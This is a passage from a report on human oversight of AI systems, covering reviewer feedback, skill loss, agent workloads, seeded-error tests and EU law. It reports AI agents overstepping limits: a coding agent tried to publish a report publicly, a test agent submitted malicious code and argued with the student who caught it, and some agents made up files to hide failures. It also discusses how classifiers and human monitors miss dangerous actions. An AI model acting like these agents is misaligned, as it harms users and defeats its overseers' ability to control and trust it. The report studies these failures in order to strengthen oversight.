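| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

This could explain why explanations so often help less than expected. A reviewer who never learns the right answer can judge an explanation only by how plausible it sounds. If she sees the answer each time, she can learn that the AI usually reasons well about water damage, say, but badly about theft.

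No study in the analysis varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, and Berger and colleagues say their results are correlational. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose tasks that are easier to learn. The direction of the effect stayed the same when Berger and colleagues adjusted for each of the other features recorded in the meta-analysis. In three studies that had data for every case, they also found that participants came to follow a better-performing AI only when the task contained signals they could learn from.

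The physicians in the drug experiments saw every outcome and still failed to learn, but outcomes were less useful to them than the right answer would have been. If a patient recovered after taking the drug, the physician couldn't know whether he would have recovered anyway. To find out that the labels were worthless, she would have had to leave some patients untreated and keep track of four recovery rates. By contrast, feedback after a heart recording could simply be "this one was abnormal".

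Many real jobs provide the less useful kind of feedback, and provide it late. A radiologist who recalls a woman learns the result of the biopsy, but if the radiologist clears a woman who has a tumour, the diagnosis may come a year later at another hospital. An insurer seldom learns that it paid a fraudulent claim. An organisation can make up for this by regularly giving reviewers past cases whose answers it has established. Reviewers would judge each case with the AI's output in front of them, then see the right answer immediately. Recent cases are better, because lessons about last year's AI may be wrong for the current version.

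### Losing the skill to check

All these remedies assume that the reviewer could find the right answer if she tried. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can gradually take that ability away. Designers automate the parts of a job they can and leave a person to watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over demands more skill than routine work because something unusual has happened, but the person is out of practice because the machine normally does the job. Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant still have the skills they learned while running it by hand, but their successors won't. The concern about future call screeners is the same argument.

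The best-known evidence in medicine is the 2025 colonoscopy study mentioned earlier, which compared periods of about three months before and after four Polish centres began using AI routinely. The six-percentage-point drop in detection without AI means doctors found adenomas in about a fifth fewer patients, which would be a serious loss if AI caused it.

The study can't establish that, because the patients before and after were different people and nobody assigned them at random. Once AI was available, doctors may have used it for some kinds of patients and not others, which would change the group examined without it. Staffing and workload could also have changed. A stronger study would assign some doctors to use AI and others to continue without it, then test both groups unaided. Sánchez's review searched four databases up to August 2026 but still relies on this one before-and-after comparison,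 and he concludes that the evidence doesn't show how large or lasting such losses are.

A loss of unaided skill also has to be weighed against what the AI adds. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they didn't. In another trial, with 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. If AI raises the detection rate by nine points when doctors use it, but using it lowers their unaided rate by six, a hospital will find adenomas in more patients overall as long as it uses AI in more than 40% of examinations. This is a rough guide, because the trials measured the benefit for doctors who hadn't had much time to lose their skills.

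The calculation also leaves out the reviewer's role as a safeguard. If doctors become worse at working without AI, a hospital can't count on them to notice when the AI misses something, or to carry on as before during a software failure. It might accept that decline if the AI were always available and always worked. To preserve skills, Bainbridge recommended that operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. Similarly, each doctor could do a few examinations a week without AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that judging before seeing the AI's answer might also preserve skills, but they didn't test this. Either practice would give the hospital a record of unaided performance, so it could see a decline early and compare doctors who use AI a lot with those who use it little.

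## When AI agents produce more than people can review

A doctor who checks an AI's diagnosis judges one answer, but someone who supervises an AI agent has to judge a series of actions. The agent may open a customer's record, compare it with an invoice, issue a refund and send an email before anyone reviews its work.

The more actions an agent takes, the more likely it is to make at least one error. Suppose it takes 15 actions an hour and each has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all 15 are right is 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%, so roughly one hour in four contains an error. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes will do better. But one early error can also make all the later work wrong. If an agent processing a refund opens the wrong J. Smith's record in its second action, it may do the remaining 13 perfectly for the wrong customer. A reviewer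 who sees only the refund will find that the amount matches the invoice, and approve it.

Some actions an agent takes can't be undone. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company's coding agent, Claude Code, failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automatic check stopped it. If the report had been published, deleting the page would not have recovered any copies people had already made.

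The reviewer also often relies on the agent's own account of its work, because the full log is long and technical. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents hid their failures, for example by making up files or presenting unsupported results. Even a careful reviewer can't detect this from the agent's account alone.

### Forty agents and one reviewer

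Suppose a company runs 40 agents that each take 15 actions an hour, and a filter flags 5% of the actions for a person to review. That makes 600 actions and 30 reviews an hour. At four minutes each, the reviews take two hours, so the company needs two full-time reviewers. If it has only one, she has two minutes per case to keep up. If she takes four, the backlog grows by 15 cases an hour. After eight hours, 120 cases are waiting, which would take her another eight hours to review.

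Even two reviewers would struggle, because they would have no spare time to catch up after a busy ten minutes or a difficult case. Three would each be busy two-thirds of the time. Any agent that needs approval has to wait, so the company will feel pressure to hurry the reviewers or flag fewer decisions.

If the filter flagged only 2.5% of actions, one reviewer could spend four minutes on each of 15 cases an hour, but another 15 actions would go ahead without review. The deferral thresholds described earlier can help the company decide which cases she should review, but they don't give her more time. Four minutes may also be too short, since she may need to read the previous 13 actions to understand the fourteenth.

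### A company that doubled its pull requests

Software companies already have this problem. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

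The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, because it also had more active developers, but its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The next table applies the human review and comment shares to 100 pull requests at the start and the corresponding 310 at the end, so its figures are approximate.

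| | Before | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals were surely correct, because good code may need no comment.

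Despite this, the usual quality indicators hardly changed. He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although a footnote reports that it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. The researchers reasonably interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but neither rate measures review well.

The merge rate can rise when review gets worse. Suppose ten of every 100 changes contain a serious fault. A careful reviewer who blocks six of them has a merge rate of 94%, while one who approves everything without looking has a rate of 100%.

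The revert rate is more informative because it depends on what happens after the merge, but it counts only faults that somebody noticed, traced to a particular change and chose to undo. It misses faults that developers repair with a new change. The researchers estimate that bug fixes per developer at this company grew 2.6-fold, while all pull requests per developer grew 1.8-fold. They can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature, which is reassuring but only a rough check. Neither the merge rate nor the revert rate measures undiscovered defects, service failures or code that will be hard to maintain. To find out whether review got worse, the company would need experienced engineers to re-examine random samples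 of merged changes from before and after.

Findings from one company with generous AI budgets may not hold elsewhere, and evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined AI-related projects from 224 organisations. By June 2026, human comments per line of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on changes with detectable AI use and to 46% on the rest. Longer changes could explain part of the fall, because reviewers may not write twice as many comments on twice as much code. People reviewed about 80% of the changes without detectable AI use throughout, but under 30% of those from accounts that submitted hundreds of changes each quarter.

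Some projects seem to skip review selectively. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), merging without review is a minority practice, and projects that do it skip review for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of their bug fixes. But *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most changes people made with AI were closed without explicit review, and that contributors who did not own the code received less scrutiny than core members, the reverse of what a cautious project would want. Fast approval isn't always a sign of neglect. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), projects merged agents' changes faster than people's on average, yet changes from four of the five agents drew more comments. The agents' changes may have been merged faster because their tasks were narrower.

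### Approving almost everything

Another way to keep people involved is to make the agent ask before it acts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its requests for permission to act, but reject 39% of the whole plans it presents. Neither figure measures how good users' judgement is, since most of the requests are probably safe to approve, and users may reject a sound plan because they wanted something else.

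To measure people's judgement directly, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. A second AI system, used as a classifier to judge each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Adding these testers to the classifier would have made almost no difference. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. The testers refused about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed and 15% of those it blocked, so the two tended to miss the same commands.

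Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a mistake. Anthropic also doesn't report what share of safe commands the classifier or the testers blocked, so readers can't work out the full downside of either arrangement. But real users often avoid the requests too, starting a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off.

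The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage more with one substantial decision than with dozens of small ones. A plan also lets the reviewer see the whole chain of steps, but the agent may not follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

### The argument that oversight wears people down

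Mitchell and colleagues argue that such failures are a consequence of how developers design agents. In their view, "oversight degrades the overseer", and the damage can feed on itself:

1. The agent does most of the work, so its user gets less practice and loses track of what is happening.
2. The agent produces long logs and frequent requests, so she tires and starts approving out of habit.
3. Developers treat approvals and completed tasks as signs of success, and may train the next version on them.
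4. The next version produces confident plans that are easy to skim, and she approves them even more readily.

The second step has some support. In Anthropic's test, people refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been hasty from the start.

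Evidence for the other steps is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues base the case for lasting loss of skill mainly on studies of other automation, experiments with chatbots and developers' own accounts. The last two steps resemble what can happen when developers train a chatbot on human approval, but the paper presents them as a potential risk and does not show them happening in a deployed agent.

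One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent's user has to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. This shows that the job is harder, but not that people can't learn it. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but say that an interface can't prevent exhaustion after hours of approvals, and that explanations can mislead. Their proposals therefore cover working conditions as well as software.

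| Kind of remedy | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Deliberate friction | The user records her own view first; the agent stops for verification before a consequential step |
| Choice of decisions | The agent acts freely within set limits; the user reviews related actions as a batch; software checks whatever needs no judgement |
| Monitoring | Managers watch review times and rejection rates, plant known errors, and compare agents' summaries with raw logs |
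| Training | Staff regularly do the work without AI and learn to recognise when their attention is slipping |
| Workload | Breaks, rotation between tasks, and shared shifts for long jobs |
| Design of the role | The reviewer knows the subject, gains nothing from approving, and has no output target that discourages scrutiny |

Many of these take time. If deliberate friction adds one minute to each review, the company with 40 agents needs 150 minutes of review an hour, or two and a half reviewers. Reviewing actions in batches could save time because the reviewer would not have to reconstruct the context for each one, but she would see irreversible actions too late to prevent them. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that staff may learn to satisfy the measurements without reviewing any better.

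The proposals draw on research into other kinds of automation, and their effect on people who supervise agents is largely unknown. One of them, asking people to judge first, had no overall benefit in the heart-sound experiment. A company should probably start with the proposals that reduce the number of decisions, because the others add work for reviewers who are already short of time.

### Malicious code that people caught

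An incident in July 2026 shows that human review of agents can work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the cybersecurity abilities of advanced AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent went beyond its task, submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and tried to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some usual safeguards, so the incident doesn't show how often agents would do this in ordinary use.

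SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a student had examined the code and warned the maintainer. The agent disputed the warning, and the student began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used another AI to help evaluate it, and confirmed that he had been right.

The incident shows that people can sometimes catch a capable agent's harmful actions. But it is a single case, and a similar attempt that succeeded might have gone unnoticed. AISI describes the margin as narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

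The student's case doesn't refute Mitchell and colleagues, because their argument is about people who have to supervise an agent while using it for their own work. The student had not delegated anything to this agent and did not need the change. He could concentrate on one piece of code and test it without relying on the agent's account. Someone answering her sixtieth permission request of the day has none of these advantages. A company can provide some of them by sending reviewers fewer cases and giving them a safe place to test an agent's output.

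### What the alternatives give up

A company that can't review every action properly has to decide which protection to give up. If it requires approval only for irreversible actions, and one action in 100 is irreversible, its 40 agents will generate six approvals an hour. One reviewer could then spend up to ten minutes on each. But the company would no longer review anything else in advance, including small errors that are easy to reverse one at a time but not once there are a thousand. It also has to recognise which actions are irreversible, and it may not be able to tell from the name of a command. Anthropic points out that sending code to a repository can be routine or a leak, depending on whether the repository is private or public.

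Limits on an agent's permissions work even when nobody is paying attention. An agent that can't reach the payments system can't issue a wrong refund. But the limits also make the agent less useful, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating an agent in this way as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Choosing the right limits also depends on predicting what the agent will do with its access. AISI gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, and did not expect them to use it to contact real people.

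When people monitor agents and can stop them, the agents can work without waiting for approval, but people lose the chance to prevent the first harmful action. An agent that takes 15 actions an hour, or one every four minutes, may act again while the person is still reading the alert. In the AISI incident, staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, and AISI is now adding monitoring that can block actions during a test. The person monitoring an agent needs the authority to stop it immediately, even if the alarm might be false.

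Sampling misses most individual errors but can estimate how common they are. Bodkin and colleagues propose using it to test whether the people responsible for AI-assisted research understand the work. Auditors would choose a piece of work at short notice and ask the team to explain it without help from AI. If nobody on the team understood an important part, any release that depended on it would have to wait. The auditors would not need to examine everything, because they would be looking for a widespread loss of understanding. By the same calculation as for the insurer's monthly audit, if 5% of all pieces of work would fail, 45 random audits give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.95⁴⁵), and 90 audits give a 99% chance. If 25% would fail, 17 audits are enough for a 99% chance.

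The audits, like the insurer's random sample, would leave most failures uncorrected. The proposal is also untested, and Bodkin and colleagues recommend a pilot without binding consequences. An ordinary company could borrow the basic idea by asking an employee to explain something she approved last week.

These methods can work together. The company with 40 agents could limit their permissions, give its reviewer five minutes for each of the six irreversible actions an hour, and have her spend the other half hour reading complete chains from the raw logs. An automatic monitor could watch the rest.

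### An AI that helps the reviewer

A second AI could read the log and mark the parts the reviewer should check. If this reduced each review from four minutes to two, one person could handle all 30 flagged actions. But the reviewer might judge less independently, particularly if she reads the second AI's summary instead of the log.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested two simple kinds of assistance. In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, choosing between two possible answers each time. They could question an AI model that they knew was usually but not always right. Their final answers were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI when it was asked directly.

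Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better than the others on the questions the AI got wrong. That result is encouraging because a reviewer is there to catch the AI's errors, but it needs confirmation because the comparison was not planned.

The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, researching each one online for about 20 minutes. All saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning before they began their research, and half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to help them check its answer. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. They would have scored 75% by accepting every answer from GPT-4. A separate group without AI help also scored 73%, but it had only ten people, so the comparison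 is rough.

The participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what a person already believes. A wrong answer usually contains some true statements, and someone who verifies those may conclude that the whole answer is right. The same could happen to a reviewer who confirms that an agent opened the invoice and calculated the refund correctly, but never checks whether it had the right customer.

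The models in these experiments are old, the participants were not experts, and choosing between two answers is much simpler than reviewing an agent's log. The assistance was also weak, since experts thought only about 40% of GPT-4's suggested research questions were likely to help. A better assistant might still help. In the nudge trial described earlier, ratings from three other models helped physicians checking ChatGPT's advice.

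As with the AI reviewers described earlier, an assistant is less likely to repeat the agent's mistakes if it comes from a different developer and reads the raw log instead of the agent's summary. It should also point the reviewer to something she can check in a few seconds, such as a name on the invoice that differs from the name on the account.

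## Testing the reviewers and deciding who answers for errors

An organisation that gives its reviewers more time, better records or a second AI still has to find out whether the reviewers catch more errors. The easiest figure to collect is how often they agree with the AI, but a high agreement rate can mean either that the AI is good or that the reviewers aren't paying attention. Here are two imaginary offices that each handle 1,000 cases.

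| | Good AI, attentive reviewer | Poor AI, inattentive reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI errors | 20 | 100 |
| Errors she corrects | 15 | 15 |
| Right answers she spoils | 10 | 10 |
| Outputs she leaves alone | 975 | 975 |
| Errors left at the end | 15 | 95 |

Both reviewers agree with the AI 97.5% of the time, although one catches 75% of its errors and the other 15%. To tell them apart, a manager needs cases whose right answers she already knows. She can get these by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real cases. If she gave each reviewer 60 seeded errors, the first would catch about 45 and the second about nine.

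### A test with seeded errors

Airports and laboratories already test people this way. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that the US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray images. American clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples, or face sanctions. The researchers, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, know of no published test like this for the people who review AI agents at the leading AI companies. Apollo has planted faults to test two of those companies' AI monitors.

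An insurer could test its claims reviewers as follows:

1. Choose real mistakes from the AI's past work, in roughly the proportions in which it makes them.
2. Have two experts decide each case independently, without seeing the AI's answer, and drop the cases on which they disagree.
3. Copy each old claim, change the names and dates, and attach an output with one known mistake.
4. Prepare a much larger number of old claims with correct outputs in the same way.
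5. Mark all the test claims in a field that reviewers can't see, so that the payment system ignores them whatever the reviewers decide.
6. Record each reviewer's final answer and the time she took.
7. Compare the results with a minimum catch rate and a maximum false-override rate set beforehand.
8. Repeat the test with fresh errors whenever the model changes.

The second step matters because experts may not agree that a seeded error is an error. In a pilot study for *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), ten annotators rated the same 50 supposed errors from an experiment on overseeing hospital AI. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people, was only 0.28 on whether each decision contained an error and 0.04 on whether it was unacceptable. If a hospital seeded cases like these, a reviewer who accepted one might be right.

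*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) recommends introducing one known change at a time when checking AI's judgement in science. The same rule helps when testing human reviewers. If a test claim contains two mistakes and the reviewer rejects it, the insurer can't tell which one she noticed.

The insurer can put the test claims in the live queue or run a shadow test, in which reviewers judge a separate batch that affects nobody. Live seeding shows how reviewers work under ordinary pressure. A shadow test is safer where a fake case could delay a real one, as in an emergency department, but the reviewers will usually know that it is a test. With either method, reviewing 60 seeded errors and 600 correct claims at four minutes each takes 44 hours, which the insurer could spread over several reviewers and a few months.

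If a filter decides which claims reach a reviewer, the insurer should also plant errors in claims before they go through the filter. If the filter passes on 40% of the errors and the reviewer catches 75% of those, she catches only 30% of all errors. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the share of planted errors that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. This measurement matters most when people see very little of the work. Anthropic reports that its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week and that people review about 50.

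For agents, the insurer should also measure how long a harmful action continues after someone notices it. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

### Interpreting 45 catches out of 60

Suppose the insurer's reviewers catch 45 of 60 seeded errors, a catch rate of 75%. Another 60 errors would probably give a slightly different figure, so the insurer needs a range. The Wilson method gives a 95% interval from the observed rate *p* and the number of errors *n*:

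(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

With *p* = 0.75 and *n* = 60, this is (0.782 ± 0.114) / 1.064, or about 63% to 84%. If the insurer's minimum is 70%, the reviewers' 75% is above it, but their true catch rate could still be below it. They would have to catch at least 49 of the 60 errors for the whole interval to lie above 70%. With four times as many errors and the same catch rate, the interval would be about half as wide, from 69% to 80%.

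The result is weak evidence about individual reviewers. If six reviewers each received ten of the errors, the interval would be 49% to 94% for one who caught eight and 24% to 76% for one who caught five. The insurer shouldn't reward or discipline anyone based on these individual scores.

Suppose the reviewers also wrongly change 18 of the 600 correct outputs, a false-override rate of 3%, with an interval of 1.9% to 4.7%. They then reduce errors if the AI is right less than about 96% of the time, by the break-even formula given earlier. That break-even point ranges from 95.4% to 96.6% given the uncertainty about the catch rate, and from 94.1% to 97.5% given the uncertainty about the false-override rate. The test therefore needs many more correct outputs than seeded errors.

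The insurer can work out the minimum catch rate from the number of errors it will accept. Suppose the AI gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong and the insurer wants no more than 30 wrong after review. Reviewers who wrongly overturn 1% of the AI's right answers then need to catch 59% of its errors, while those who overturn 3% need to catch 97%, which is hardly realistic. Setting a minimum catch rate without limiting false overrides would also encourage reviewers to reject anything that looked doubtful.

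### How seeding can mislead

The seeded errors may be easier to find than real ones. Suppose the 60 seeded errors include 20 visible slips, 20 mistakes that need expertise and 20 omissions, and the reviewers catch 19, 16 and 10 of them. If 10% of the AI's real errors are slips, 30% need expertise and 60% are omissions, the reviewers will catch about 64% of the real errors, compared with 75% of the seeded ones.

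Omissions are particularly easy to leave out of a test, because inserting a mistake is simpler than deciding what a complete answer should contain. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were omissions. Litvak did not measure false positives, so a system could have scored well by criticising almost everything. He also notes that nobody knows how closely the planted errors match those in real papers.

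*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar weakness in AI systems that check clinical notes. The systems did better when they first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, but even the best method caught only a little over a third of the notes with an omission. These studies tested AI, but human reviewers may have the same difficulty, since a missing allergy leaves nothing on the page to notice. The same paper cites research by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients.

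Seeded errors can also look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that the weapon images projected at airports sometimes have visual flaws or appear in unrealistic situations. An insurance reviewer who notices that test claims have odd reference numbers can likewise catch every seeded error without getting better at finding real ones. The insurer should therefore prepare the correct test claims in the same way as those with seeded errors. If reviewers reject the correct ones unusually often too, they are probably recognising the test.

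Airports use projected weapons partly to improve detection, because real ones are so rare that screeners may stop expecting them. The measured catch rate therefore describes screeners who regularly see fake weapons. If an insurer seeds errors for a month and then stops, its reviewers may become less alert again. It can avoid this by seeding a few errors permanently. Pistillo and colleagues add that such tests probably overstate real detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

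### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include systems for hiring, credit scoring and some uses in education, public administration and medicine. The main duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and must identify oversight measures that it either builds in or leaves to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

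The provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its outputs correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override an output;
- stop it safely.

Sterz and colleagues explain that Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 adds a rule for systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

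These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them from August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as deciding who receives public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as many medical devices.

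Article 14 requires "effective" oversight but doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm, for example, that the system has a stop button and that someone has told the overseer about automation bias. This takes few resources, but an office whose reviewer catches 15% of errors could pass. The auditor could instead test whether overseers detect wrong outputs and correctly override them. That requires expertise in studying people, the results may not apply in other settings, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the test.

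Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running a test when the checklist gives no clear result. They warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if an organisation explains its choices only afterwards. Setting a minimum catch rate before a seeded-error test would make it harder to justify a poor result afterwards. But such a test needs right answers, and some of the law's aims don't have them. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that a system can't satisfy all at once.

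Sterz and colleagues find other gaps in the list of what overseers must be able to do. The list mentions automation bias but no other bias, and it covers understanding the system's output but not its input. The input matters because, for example, the call screeners would not have discovered the database fault just by interpreting their tool's scores carefully.

### Meaningful intervention under the GDPR

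Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

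The article therefore raises the questions of whether a person took enough part in the original decision for it not to be "solely" automated, and whether a person really reconsiders the decision if someone complains afterwards.

In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data-protection authorities said that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by inventing human involvement. The oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies an automated profile without influencing the result does not meet this standard. British law now similarly treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

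The timing of the intervention also matters. Under the SCHUFA ruling, a bank that draws strongly on a credit score can't rely on a clerk's signature at the end.

The 2018 guidelines set no maximum agreement rate, and the example of the two offices shows why such a limit would work badly. Records of reviewers opening the files, changing some outcomes for good reasons and catching seeded errors would be better evidence. An organisation should also check the current wording of Article 22, because the European Commission proposed changes to it in November 2025.

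### When a rule protects a flawed system

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Green argues that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make flawed systems look legitimate. If critics say a benefits algorithm is unreliable, for example, the agency can reply that an official reviews every decision. Green wants agencies to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that people can oversee it before they rely on oversight as a safeguard.

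His claim about people's abilities is too broad if he means that people never help. People improved on the AI in the bird-classification experiment, and the call screeners corrected some wrong scores. But the bail judges and many of the physicians in the trials described earlier did worse than the algorithm alone, so an agency can't assume that its own staff will help.

A seeded-error test could supply some of the evidence that Green asks for, but it could also become a new way to defend a bad system. Doctors using the health score that predicted cost might catch every seeded error in individual patients' scores, and the hospital could advertise that result while the tool kept underestimating how sick Black patients were. The agency therefore has to check what the algorithm measures before testing the reviewers.

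In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe a related mistake, the "MABA-MABA trap". The name stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", the kind of comparison in Fitts's list. Policymakers fall into the trap when they try to fix an algorithm's weakness by adding a person. The combined system then has problems that neither the algorithm nor the person had alone. An official who judges hardship well when she interviews claimants may judge it badly when she has two minutes and a score on her screen.

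Crootof and colleagues propose regulating the whole system of people and machines, and they point to railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as examples of successful regulation. They don't argue for or against giving decisions to algorithms, and they admit that they disagree with each other about it. Under their approach, a rule that requires a caseworker to approve every refusal of benefits would include other requirements too. It could limit her caseload, guarantee her access to the claimant's file and require regular tests.

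### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person in an automated system can shield the technology and the organisation behind it from criticism, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, that person takes the blame despite having had little control over it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A light on the control panel indicated that the system had sent a valve the signal to close. The operators took this to mean that the valve was closed, but it was stuck open. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, although the panel had misled them.

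A seeded-error test makes it harder to shift blame in this way. If the insurer's AI gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong and its reviewers catch 75% of errors, the insurer should expect about 12 errors to get past them. Someone in management accepted that number by putting the system into use. When one of those errors harms a customer, the reviewer may deserve blame if she approved the claim without opening the file, but not just for missing an error that careful reviewers often miss.

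According to Sterz and colleagues, three of their four conditions for effective oversight also make a person morally responsible: power over the outcome, sufficient knowledge and self-control. A reviewer who can't open the customer's file lacks sufficient knowledge, so on this account she isn't responsible for an error that only the file would have revealed, even if she signed the decision.

Several people can be responsible for the same error. The provider may have hidden a known weakness, the deployer may have set an impossible workload, and the reviewer may have been careless. Sterz and colleagues caution that this is a moral account and that legal definitions of responsibility differ. An organisation should still write down who answers for what before anything goes wrong. When Gaube and colleagues applied their oversight template to hiring, they found a risk that the division of responsibility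 between two official overseers would become unclear.

### Reasons to involve people that accuracy doesn't measure

Crootof and colleagues list many roles for a human reviewer besides reducing errors, including justifying decisions, protecting the dignity of the people affected, accepting accountability, and slowing a process that would otherwise move too fast. Someone who loses her disability benefit may reasonably want an official to explain why, listen to her, and have the power to change the decision, even if the algorithm makes fewer mistakes than the official.

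This is a good argument against removing people whenever the AI is more accurate. But it doesn't justify every arrangement that includes a person, because an official who approves whatever appears on her screen provides no explanation, hearing or real accountability. An agency that gives one of these reasons should check whether people actually receive the benefit.

| Purpose | What the person has to do | What the agency can check |
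| --- | --- | --- |
| Accountability | Give reasons and answer for the decision | Whether claimants can find out who decided, and whether that person could have decided otherwise |
| Dignity | Listen to the claimant and consider her circumstances | Whether claimants say that someone heard them |
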